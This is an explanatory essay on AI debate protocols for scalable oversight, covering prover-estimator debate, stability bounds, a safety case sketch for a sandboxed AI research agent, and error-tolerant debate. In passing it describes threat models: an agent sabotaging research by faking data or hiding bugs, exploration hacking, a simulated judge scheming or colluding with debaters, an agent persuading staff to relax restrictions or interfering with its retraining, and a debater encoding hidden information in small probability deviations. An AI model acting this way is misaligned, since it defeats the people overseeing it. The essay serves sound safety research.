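They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is too large to search and neither knows where its few flaws are. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing them. Alice claims the number has no factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob can't tell which half to challenge without knowing something about the factors, and no efficient method for finding them on an ordinary computer is publicly known. If the debaters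 keep halving the range of possible factors, they reach a single candidate after about 1,024 rounds. Alice wins because the judge then does one division and correctly finds that this candidate doesn't divide the number.

The prime-counting game has the same weakness if Bob can only estimate the number of primes in a large range. Barnes and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who divides an excess evenly between the two halves at every split. If Alice's total is too high by eight, about one extra prime is left in the disputed range after three splits. With many more splits, Bob will probably miss the excess.

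The judge can't reject every long argument in which Bob suspects a flaw, because honest arguments can look the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics problems, some had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the leaves, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The same problem affects amplification, where a person can split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

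They concluded that debate can support arguments small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a possible solution that lets Bob challenge Alice to solve related problems whose answers he already knows. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask Alice which range contains a factor. If she can't tell, there is little reason to believe she knows that a given range contains no factor of RSA-2048. This works for some classes of problems but not others.

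### The protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob never has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, whose only task is to say how likely each claim is to be true. In the July 2026 version, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A program draws yes or no with that probability. Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
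2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, which an agreed rule will combine, such as a majority vote.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The program draws true or false for each subclaim from these probabilities.
4. The rule combines the draws into one result. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
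5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, the judge answers the leaf question, and this answer replaces the drawn result. Alice has to supply her evidence for the leaf without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt it to the dispute.

In steps 4 and 6, Alice's reward is

stake × a × (result − p),

where p is Bob's probability, the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains.

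In the bridge example, Bob puts the probability that the bridge is safe at 0%. He gives each of Alice's reasons 50% and adds that exactly one of them is true. Every draw then makes one reason false, so the combined result is always "not safe", as Bob predicted. Alice may pursue either reason, but she knows no more than Bob about which cables the builders used, so her expected gain is zero whether she says "too low" or "too high". If she had admitted at the start that the bridge was unsafe, she would have received the reward in step 1.

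### Stability

Bob can also try to cheat an honest Alice. Suppose 300 claims about a piece of software are all true, and the software is safe only if all of them are. Bob falsely puts the chance that it is safe at 60%. To stay consistent, he can say there is a 40% chance that exactly one claim is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of the 300. His estimate for each claim is then off by only 0.13 percentage points, so Alice can't point to a large error in any single claim, even though his overall estimate is off by 40 points.

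A rule is ρ-stable if small errors in the subanswers have a limited effect on the combined answer. More exactly, if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

Pr[the combined answer is wrong] ≤ ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of deciding by majority vote whether a drug works, when two-thirds of the studies support it. Here ρ is 4. To see why, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that the drug works. At least 50 of the 200 have to be misjudged before the majority disappears. Give each of the 200 a weight of 1/50, so that any set of mistakes that overturns the result weighs at least 1. If each study is misjudged with probability at most ε, the expected weight of the mistakes is at most 200 × 1/50 × ε, or 4ε, so the probability that their weight reaches 1 is also at most 4ε.

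The same method gives ρ for other rules:

| Rule and correct subanswers | ρ |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, all 300 studies in favour | 2 |
| Majority vote, 200 of 300 in favour | 4 |
| Majority vote, 151 of 300 in favour | 151 |
| All 300 claims must be true, and all are | 300 |

An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. It required ρ to be less than 1 and limited the error in each of Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of a subclaim given the results drawn for the subclaims before it. The corrected definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability. Under this definition, ρ is at least 1 for any rule whose result can change.

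The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose that in 4% of cases Bob's draw gets a random 50 of the 200 favourable studies wrong, and otherwise gets every study right. Each favourable study is then wrong only 1% of the time, but the majority vote fails 4% of the time. If the errors were independent, 50 of them would almost never occur together. The old definition did not cover this case, because once one study is wrong, the chance that the next is also wrong rises to about 25%.

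Stability is a natural requirement for evidence that people have to weigh. Scientists who combine studies already check whether leaving out any single study changes their conclusion. But one false step can ruin a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They don't know whether every important question can be divided this neatly.

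### What the theorems guarantee

The stakes in the July 2026 version grow by a factor of ρ at each level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the reward in step 1 is 1/256 and the stake at the leaf is 1. This growth protects an honest Alice. If Bob is wrong about her claim by 40 percentage points and wants to remain consistent, he has to be wrong about some subclaim by at least 10. Alice picks that subclaim, and Bob's penalty is as large as before because the stakes are four times higher. He can keep passing a smaller error down, but the penalty doesn't shrink, and the judge checks the claim at the bottom.

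Completeness is the guarantee for true answers. An honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however much computing power he has, if her argument is ρ-stable at every level and she can answer every subquestion in it correctly. If each of these conditions fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee holds on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

Soundness limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For every strategy she might use, Bob has one that keeps her average payoff to at most

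Pr[Alice's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small allowance that Bob can reduce by computing more. This needs neither stability nor subquestions that anyone can answer. Bob doesn't have to know the truth about each subclaim, only to give probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from it on average.

The equilibrium theorem combines the two guarantees. It assumes that Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. If each of the two conditions for completeness fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, honesty would earn Alice at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1). If she is wrong on a fraction γ of questions, she earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. If η is ε/ρ^(d+1) and each debater's strategy is within η of its best response, then γ is less than 5ε, so Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly,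 or more than 95% when ε is 1%.

This is an average over the questions used in training, and the 5% that may be wrong could be any of them. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small. The computation also grows in proportion to 1/η², and with ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 1%, that factor alone is about 655 million. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a process that improves his probabilities step by step, but nobody can run this process, because every step requires the true answers. Training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

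Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. The protocol stops obfuscated arguments from making dishonesty a winning strategy, but it also puts long, delicate honest arguments at a disadvantage. If Alice knows the right answer but can support it only with an unstable argument, Bob can cast doubt on it by slightly lowering many probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that debate can't settle such questions even when both debaters know the answer.

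An early attempt to train the two roles failed for more basic reasons. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models as the judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through gradient-based training, and say that insufficient scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their experiment can't establish this, since the models were small, the debates were shallow and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They did not test obfuscated arguments.

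### Sampling instead of estimating

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive her argument is to mistakes, and she loses if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using weights like those in the drug example, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge checks a leaf.

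Suppose Alice says that 200 of 300 studies support the drug, when at most half do. At least 50 of the 200 must be misreported, so if Bob picks one of them at random, his chance of picking a false claim is at least one in four. If his chance is at least 1/ρ at every level, he reaches a false leaf after d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, and 293 debates would expose the lie with at least 99% probability. Checking the whole argument, with 300 subclaims at every split, would take 27 million judgments.

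Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, not which parts are false. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. These properties make the guarantee stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, and should make training more stable.

It helps little with the bridge. Alice needs both of her reasons to be true at each split, so ρ is 2. After ten splits, Bob's chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024, no better than if he picked one of the 1,024 claims at random.

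### The judge in these theorems

Both protocols assume that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, and they define the truth by these answers. The 1 − 5ε in the equilibrium theorem is therefore the share of questions on which Alice agrees with the full computation, not the share on which the judge is right about the world.

As in doubly-efficient debate, Bob must predict the judge's mistakes. If he gives a low probability to a flawed drug study that the judge will accept, Alice can say "too low" and win. The prover-estimator theorems allow an average-case failure by the debaters but no failure by the judge, random or systematic. Doubly-efficient debate does allow the judge's replies to vary.

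### How far the judge's errors spread

Stability was introduced to limit Bob's errors, but it also limits the effect of the judge's errors. The following derivation is in neither paper. It concerns the full computation, in which the judge answers every leaf question and the rules combine the answers through d levels.

Suppose that every rule is ρ-stable and that the judge answers each leaf question wrongly with probability at most ε. By the definition of stability, each answer one level up is wrong with probability at most ρε. These answers are the inputs to the next level, where the limit is ρ²ε, and so on up to the top:

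Pr[the final answer is wrong] ≤ ρ^d × ε.

With ρ = 4, three levels and a judge who is wrong 0.1% of the time, the limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, 1.6% and 6.4%. The errors don't have to be independent, since stability allows for subanswers that fail together. If they are independent, a majority vote with 200 of 300 studies in favour will be wrong far less often than the limit suggests.

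The table shows the highest error rate at the leaves for which the bound keeps the final error to 5%.

| Levels | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 1,280 |
| 5 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 20,480 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,480 | 1 in 21 million |

People may be able to meet the first row's requirements on easy questions. The last entry is far beyond what anyone could confirm by testing human judges. Shallow arguments with plenty of evidence at each level are therefore much safer than deep ones, even if every step is stable.

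For a chain of claims that must all be true, ρ is the number of claims, and the bound is the same sum of error rates as for the 100-step chains in amplification. If the right answer is no because one claim is false, the judge can accept the chain only by misjudging that claim, which happens with probability at most 1%. Random errors are therefore much more likely to make the judge reject a sound chain than accept one with a false claim.

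The judge's errors also affect the sampling protocol. If Alice loses as soon as one of the 293 debates goes against her, a judge who is wrong 0.1% of the time will reject about a quarter of true claims. It would be better to hold more debates and count her losses. In 1,000 debates, an honest Alice would lose about once and a dishonest one at least 15 times on average, so a limit of six losses would separate them more than 99% of the time if the judge's errors are independent. But this works only if the judge's error rate ε is well below 1/ρ^d, which is 1.6% in this example, or equivalently if ρ^d × ε is well below 1. If the error rate is higher than 1.6%, an honest Alice whose leaf questions are hard to judge could lose more often than a liar whose questions are easy.

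The bound doesn't cover a leaf question that the judge always gets wrong, because ε has to hold for every leaf and one such question raises it to 100%. The final answer may still be right, since one misjudged study among 300 doesn't overturn a two-thirds majority. But if the judge always overlooks a certain kind of flaw and Alice can choose which studies to cite, she can search for studies with that flaw. She needs only about 50 of them to turn a two-thirds majority against the drug into a majority for it. Since nobody knows in advance which studies the judge will misjudge, the protocol would need some way to set suspect judgments aside.

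## A safety case that states the assumption openly

In the theorems behind prover-estimator debate, the judge's answers count as the truth. Anyone who wants to deploy a system trained this way also has to show that those answers match reality often enough. Buhl and colleagues made this an explicit claim in their 2025 safety case sketch, and listed evidence that might support it and facts that could undermine it.

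A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for more capable future systems. Buhl and colleagues break a top-level claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. They also record "defeaters", possible facts that would make the evidence invalid or insufficient. A safety case sketch can leave the evidence for a claim blank where the research doesn't exist yet. Buhl and colleagues say their argument is not strong with current techniques.

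### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take people one or two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The questions can be conceptual or empirical but can't call for value judgments. A second copy of the system, which can't run code, advises the developers and needs its own safety case.

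The main danger in the sketch is sabotage. For example, the agent might fake data or hide a bug so that the company draws a false conclusion. The argument that it won't succeed has four key claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, so that it is close to a global equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The agent's error rate stays below a limit ε during deployment.
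4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a debater deliberately avoids a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. A commenter on the version that UK AISI posted online argued that a full solution would be almost as hard as alignment, because it would have to make an AI reveal anything it knows that people could check. A solution would help only if the judge is good, because debaters who explore every strategy will find the judge's blind spots.

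The second claim covers both parts of the general safety argument for debate, which are that debate reproduces the full computation M and that M's answers are true. Whether those answers are true depends on M's structure, its stability and the accuracy of the judge's answers.

### Two gaps between verdict and truth

A simulated judge S would give most of the verdicts, so Buhl and colleagues split the claim about the judge in two. The human's systematic error relative to reality must be small, and so must the simulated judge's systematic error relative to the human.

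They leave out random errors, which they expect to average out over training. If a judge reverses 10% of verdicts at random, a debater with the true answer still wins 90% of the time.

The two gaps add up. Suppose that people misjudge 2% of leaf questions and S disagrees with them on 3%. S can be wrong only where people are wrong or where it disagrees with them, so

Pr[S is wrong] ≤ Pr[H is wrong] + Pr[S disagrees with H] = 2% + 3% = 5%.

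On yes-or-no questions the total could be as low as 1%, because disagreeing with a human who is wrong gives the right answer.

The sum is valid only if both rates come from the same distribution of questions. Suppose the 2% was measured on ordinary questions and the 3% on the leaf questions of trained debaters. If some questions are ten times as likely in debates as elsewhere, people could be wrong about 20% of the leaf questions, and the limit rises to 23%. Debaters have a reason to raise both rates, since a flaw in the imitation can win a debate just as well as a human mistake.

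Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates to address the first gap. In mathematics and other fields with known answers, developers could compare the judges' verdicts with the truth. In other fields, they could at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether known biases affect them.

Buhl and colleagues list three doubts about this evidence, one of which is how low the error rate has to be. For example, under the stability bound for prover-estimator debate, with ρ = 4 and three levels, keeping the final error to 5% allows one mistake in 1,280 at each leaf, so the two gaps together would have to stay below 0.08%.

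Results from mathematics also may not carry over to other subjects. A judge who reliably spots a false step in a proof may be much worse at telling whether an experiment measures what it is meant to. Research on debate training still leaves this question open. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) defers tasks without automatic scoring to future work, even though it describes them as the ones where scalable oversight is most valuable.

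The last doubt is about unknown biases. Without an answer key, the people who decide whether a verdict looks reasonable may share the judge's bias.

For the second gap, Buhl and colleagues worry mostly that the simulated judge might scheme by deliberately misreporting what a human would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They propose tests to show that the model isn't good enough at deception and strategic reasoning to do this. The simulated judge only has to match people, so it could be much weaker than the debaters. But it also has to follow a dispute about AI research well enough to predict an expert's verdict, and they leave open whether the argument would work for a model that capable.

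A simulated judge that can't scheme may still be inaccurate. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgments through debate but weaker AI models did not, so giving a model the role of judge doesn't make it respond to arguments as people do. Developers would have to keep comparing the model's judgments with people's as the debaters learn, because a new style of argument may affect them differently.

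Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They are tentatively optimistic that better tools, better selection of judges, and protocols that let debaters block suspect questions will help.

### How many errors the setting can absorb

Nobody can say in advance where the judge's remaining errors are, so Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses every error to do as much harm as possible. The safety case then depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that would amount to successful sabotage.

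Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and 1% of its actions are bad, an average of ten per run. The following figures, which are not from the sketch, show how likely the agent is to reach Z in a single run.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Errors independent | Errors concentrated in some runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | up to 100% |
| 20 | 0.3% | up to 50% |
| 30 | 1 in 5 million | up to 33% |
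| 100 | practically 0% | up to 10% |

The first row shows why the sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't do much damage. If one bad action were enough to cause a disaster, an error rate of 1% would almost guarantee one.

The last column shows a weakness that remains in low-stakes settings. An agent that behaves perfectly in two runs out of three and takes 30 bad actions in the third also has an average error rate of 1%. Resetting the datacentre stops the agent from building on earlier sabotage, but it doesn't prevent this pattern, because the agent could misbehave whenever a certain topic comes up, which requires no memory. Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from the error rate, but a convincing case would also need a limit on how strongly errors cluster.

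The developers also have a separately trained version of the model debate the finished paper several times, and they use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate has a 10% chance of a random error, a false paper passes five debates once in 100,000 attempts, and a sound one passes 59% of the time. But if the judge always overlooks the flaw in a false paper, that paper passes all five.

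The third key claim relies on retraining during deployment. Debates evaluate everything the agent does, and the developers retrain it every k steps with the same reward as before. If the agent only pretended to be honest during training, or meets unfamiliar questions and starts to go wrong, the next update should push it back. Buhl and colleagues give a formula for the total loss over T decisions. If r is the most that a single decision can cost and ε′ is the error rate at equilibrium, the loss grows no faster than

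r × k × √T + r × ε′ × T.

The first term is the loss while the agent adapts. When the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this loss grows only tenfold, so the loss per decision shrinks. The second term is the loss from errors the agent would make even at equilibrium, and it never falls per decision. Retraining keeps the agent close to what the judge rewards, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors.

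In high-stakes settings, a disaster could happen before the next training update. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the agent propose many possible actions and training it on these before it carries one out. They also think judges plausibly make fewer mistakes when the mistakes would be more serious, so the remaining errors would do little harm. They offer no evidence for this, and debaters who benefit from serious mistakes would have a reason to look for cases where judges still make them.

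In the comments, the UK AISI team called the claim about low stakes the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might persuade staff to relax the restrictions, or it might interfere with its own retraining.

### Would the full debate find the truth?

One commenter asked why anyone needs debate if human input is good. The UK AISI team replied that debate lets people give good input on more questions, because a superhuman critic points out the flaws and the judge has to assess only one small subclaim.

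Another commenter thought that assuming good human input missed the more important question of whether the full computation would find the truth even with a reasonable judge at every leaf. A huge tree of small, sensible judgments might still lead to a bizarre conclusion. Buhl and colleagues offer only theoretical arguments that the structure of M leads to the truth. Trial debates test the judgments at the leaves, and a proof that debate reproduces M doesn't show that M is right.

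Some knowledge may not fit into M at all. An experienced researcher may sense that an experiment will fail but be unable to say why. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem in AI research, where people often can't defend their taste or their plans step by step. Another commenter had similar doubts about forecasts, such as predictions of how releasing a new AI system would affect the world. Buhl and colleagues treat such cases mainly as a limit on the questions that debate can answer. But debate could also give wrong answers to these questions if the only argument anyone can put into words supports the wrong side.

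Buhl and colleagues are more worried about terms that change their meaning between subclaims. Suppose Alice argues that an agent won't sabotage research because it is honest and honest agents don't sabotage research. In the first subclaim, "honest" means that the agent answered a set of test questions correctly. In the second, it means that the agent never tries to deceive anyone. Both subclaims are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A judge who sees one subclaim at a time will judge each one correctly, so even a perfect judge would not solve the problem. Cross-examination can, because it penalises inconsistent use of a term, but prover-estimator debate has no such check. They hope that a future protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

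Another objection was that two superhuman debaters might end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead of competing to explain subtle truths. The UK AISI team was also unsure and wanted to see experiments with better debaters. It thought recursive debate should help, because a debater can lose on a single manipulative move and can't hide it among many other claims. This is a good reason to prefer recursive debate to ordinary speeches, but only if the judge recognizes the manipulation in that one move.

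A judge can also reach the right verdict and still be left with a false impression. Buhl and colleagues concede that a paper could mislead through its framing even if all its statements are true, and that a debate about whether it contains untrue claims might not catch this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a similar problem in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice's probabilities have to be close to the judge's but need not match them exactly. With a tolerance of 1/600, for example, she can say 50.1% instead of 50% at every neutral step.

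Each deviation is too small to make Alice lose the debate. But Holland and colleagues show that a pattern of such deviations can carry information unrelated to the question, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This reduces Alice's freedom but gives the verifier more work.

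### Research tasks without clear criteria

Buhl and colleagues hoped that AI research would be a fairly easy field for judges, with less moral and emotional bias than many others. Three of the sketch's four authors were less hopeful about much the same field in the May 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, and they argue that alignment research depends on many tasks of this kind.

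One reason is that researchers can't test whether a powerful AI is dangerous by giving it a chance to do serious harm. They have to measure something else, such as its behaviour in simulated situations, and then judge what the results mean.

Splitting up the work doesn't remove such judgments. One subtask might be to decide how much weight to give an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model when judging whether the next agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, so one person's verdict may not be reliable. Bowkis and colleagues still consider decomposition useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole. Whether alignment research can be split into such subtasks is an open question.

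In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about the empirical part of the field. He thinks it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has made progress but attribute it more to repeated testing than to good judgment. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. A mistaken belief that an AI is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone runs the experiment that would reveal the mistake.

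AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as scheming_test.py, so the model being tested can tell from the filename what the test is for. Trial debates about typical human mistakes would provide little evidence about whether judges notice this kind of error.

Even if the judge is right about every piece of evidence, the overall conclusion can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers, each giving evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails.

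A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that the agent is scheming. Each of the ten studies is certain to give a reassuring result if the agent isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies would look reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. Ten reassuring results then lower the probability only to about 9%.

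A judge who looks at the papers one by one could assess all ten correctly and never notice the shared theory. The error comes from M's rule for combining the answers. Bowkis and colleagues say existing protocols don't deal with this satisfactorily. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say how subclaims depend on one another, but the protocol combines true-or-false answers by an agreed rule. A safety assessment has to combine uncertain estimates, and the connections between them may be unknown.

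Relying on fewer papers would make the connections easier to trace. But if an agent chooses which papers matter most, people have to trust that choice instead.

### Leaving some questions to a proof checker

For crisp questions, the judge at the leaf doesn't have to be human. In the comments on the sketch, Irving pointed out that the full computation can include ordinary software as well as people. If the debaters disagree about whether a function always sorts a list correctly, one of them can supply a formal proof, and a proof checker can verify every step without being affected by rhetoric.

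A person still has to write or approve the specification, which defines what the proof must establish. Suppose it requires only that the function's output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that it does.

Irving proposed that people first check specifications using questions they can judge well, and that the specifications then replace human answers in later work. There are fewer specifications than leaf questions, so people can spend much longer on each one. But if a specification is wrong, the same mistake enters every debate that uses it.

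Wei Dai doubted that this would work for philosophical questions. He argued that formal theories of how to make decisions or weigh evidence had looked right at first but later proved flawed, so nobody could quickly become confident in a new one. Irving compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but works within known limits. He suggested that an AI could explain why a question lies outside a theory's limits even if people could not follow the better theory.

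A proof checker could confirm that a program in the agent's research paper meets its specification or that a theorem follows from its assumptions. A person would still have to decide whether the experiment answers the developers' question.

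## Letting a debater strike out suspect judgments: tolerating errors in unknown places

Proof checkers can settle some leaf questions, but people have to answer the rest, and nobody can list in advance the ones they will get wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025), Irving proposed a form of debate that tolerates a limited number of systematic errors wherever they are. One debater, Bob, may overwrite some of the judge's answers. If the other debater, Alice, can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of answers being right.

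### The assumption and the rule

Irving starts with a full computation M that would be safe if the judge made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones. Real judges also make systematic mistakes. Developers may be able to handle errors in known places separately, for example by not giving the judge the affected questions. For errors in unknown places, Irving assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. He wants an assumption about people that is plausible to begin with, can be checked by experiments and makes useful protocols possible.

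In his protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a set of questions R, under two rules:

1. If the debate puts a question from R to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.
2. A question drawn from μ falls in R with probability at most ε.

Bob doesn't have to show that the judge's answers to these questions are wrong.

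Suppose the debate is about lead in a town's drinking water. The town has 99 taps, each with a laboratory report. The judge answers questions of the form "Does this report show less lead than the legal limit?" If all 99 questions are equally likely under μ and ε is 10%, Bob may overwrite up to nine answers.

| Alice's claim | Reports the judge reads as under the limit | Answers Bob must change | Winner |
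|---|---|---|---|
| The school's tap is under the limit | The school's report | 1 | Bob |
| Every tap is under the limit | 99 of 99 | 1 | Bob |
| Most taps are under the limit | 50 of 99 | 1 | Bob |
| Most taps are under the limit | 66 of 99 | 17 | Alice |

Alice loses the debate about the school even if the judge read the report correctly. Having more people read the report would not help her, because Bob can overwrite the answer to a question no matter how many people gave it. She needs other evidence, such as more samples from the same tap, and enough of it that Bob can't overwrite most of the answers.

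### Why surviving is enough

Irving states that, with unbounded debaters, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. He gives no proof, but the reasoning is short. Suppose the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, and write M(H) for M's result when the judge's answers are H. By choosing R and the new answers, Bob can replace H with any H′ that differs from it on at most a fraction ε of questions. The rest is an ordinary debate before H′, which an unbounded Alice wins if M(H′) is yes and loses if it is no. She is therefore certain to win only if

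M(H′) = yes for every H′ with Pr[H′(x) ≠ H(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

If even one H′ gives "no", an unbounded Bob can find it by trying them all.

Let H* be the correct answers. By assumption, H* differs from H on at most a fraction ε of questions, so it is one of the replacements Bob can choose. If Alice wins against every replacement, M(H*) must be yes, and M is safe when the answers are correct. Bob can challenge her without knowing which answers are correct, because he only has to find some replacement that makes her lose, and H* is always one if her claim is false.

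For example, suppose only 49 taps are under the limit, but the judge misreads nine reports in Alice's favour and counts 58. Bob can bring the count back to 49 by changing any nine of those 58 answers, whether or not the judge misread them.

The rule makes true claims harder to defend. The judge's mistakes may remove some of Alice's support, and Bob can then remove more. She can therefore count on winning only if her argument would survive a fraction 2ε of errors in the correct answers. In the town example, she needs at least 68 taps under the limit. If the true number is between 50 and 67, her claim is correct but she may lose.

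A loss therefore doesn't show that a claim is false. Alice could defend the opposite claim in a second debate. But if 55 taps are under the limit and the judge reads every report correctly, she loses both debates, and the protocol gives no answer.

### Choosing the distribution

In the example, μ covered only the town's 99 reports. Irving points out that his protocol is misleading until someone specifies whether to use the natural distribution or the induced one.

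Suppose people ordinarily read a million water reports a year, all equally likely under the natural distribution. They misread the 1% that give lead in milligrams per litre instead of micrograms. A reading of 0.02 milligrams is 20 micrograms, twice a limit of 10 micrograms, but the number looks tiny.

If Bob's allowance is 1% of the natural distribution, he can overwrite 10,000 reports, enough to cover every report in milligrams. A false claim then can't win through this blind spot, however often the debate reaches it. But Bob could also use the allowance to overwrite all 99 reports from one town. Alice would then lose every debate about that town's water, even if all the evidence supported her.

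Measuring the allowance on the induced distribution avoids this. In debates about the town, its 99 reports make up a large share of the leaf questions, so Bob can overwrite only a few of them. But the judge's error rate also has to be low on the induced distribution. If Alice can choose which reports to cite, training rewards her for citing reports that are in milligrams and over the limit. The judge may still misread only 1% of ordinary reports but most of those that come up in debates, so a 1% allowance no longer covers the mistakes.

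The bound from the code review example applies here too. Suppose no set of questions is more than C times as likely in debates as in ordinary life. That includes the set the judge gets wrong, so if the judge's error rate is ε in ordinary life, it is at most C × ε in debates. With ε = 1% and C = 20, the limit is 20%. The error rate reaches this limit if reports in milligrams go from one in 100 in ordinary life to one in five in debates.

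If developers knew C, they could raise Bob's allowance on the induced distribution to C × ε, so that it again covered all of the judge's mistakes. The table shows how much evidence Alice would then need for a claim about most of the 99 taps, assuming the taps' reports were the only leaf questions and were all equally common.

| C | Bob's allowance for ε = 1% | Answers he can overwrite | Supporting reports Alice needs |
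|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4 | 54 |
| 20 | 20% | 19 | 69 |
| 40 | 40% | 39 | 89 |
| 50 | 50% | 49 | 99 |
| 60 | 60% | 59 | No number is enough |

C can be far larger than this even when nobody tries to mislead the judge. The town's reports are about one in 10,000 of the reports people ordinarily read, but they may be the only ones that matter in a debate about the town, which would make C about 10,000. A question that never comes up in ordinary life has no finite C, and an AI system doing new research could raise many such questions.

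C is also hard to measure. Developers can compare how often each topic comes up in debates and in ordinary life, but C has to hold for every set of questions, including sets that nobody thinks to count. For example, they wouldn't notice the shift towards milligrams unless they knew that the unit matters.

In the comments on the safety case sketch, Irving described a more cautious aim. He wanted protocols that assume people are mostly right on a natural distribution and report uncertainty when debates on a new class of questions move too far from it. Such a protocol could refuse to answer unfamiliar questions instead of relying on the judge. But an honest debate about a new subject would also move away from the natural distribution, so the protocol might refuse to answer the questions people most need help with.

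### A snapshot of Bob

Even with μ settled, R can be far too large to write down. For questions 100 bits long, a complete list of which ones Bob rejects would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Irving therefore borrows a method from cross-examination and uses a copy of Bob instead of a list:

1. The debate begins with a question.
2. The developers save a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff.
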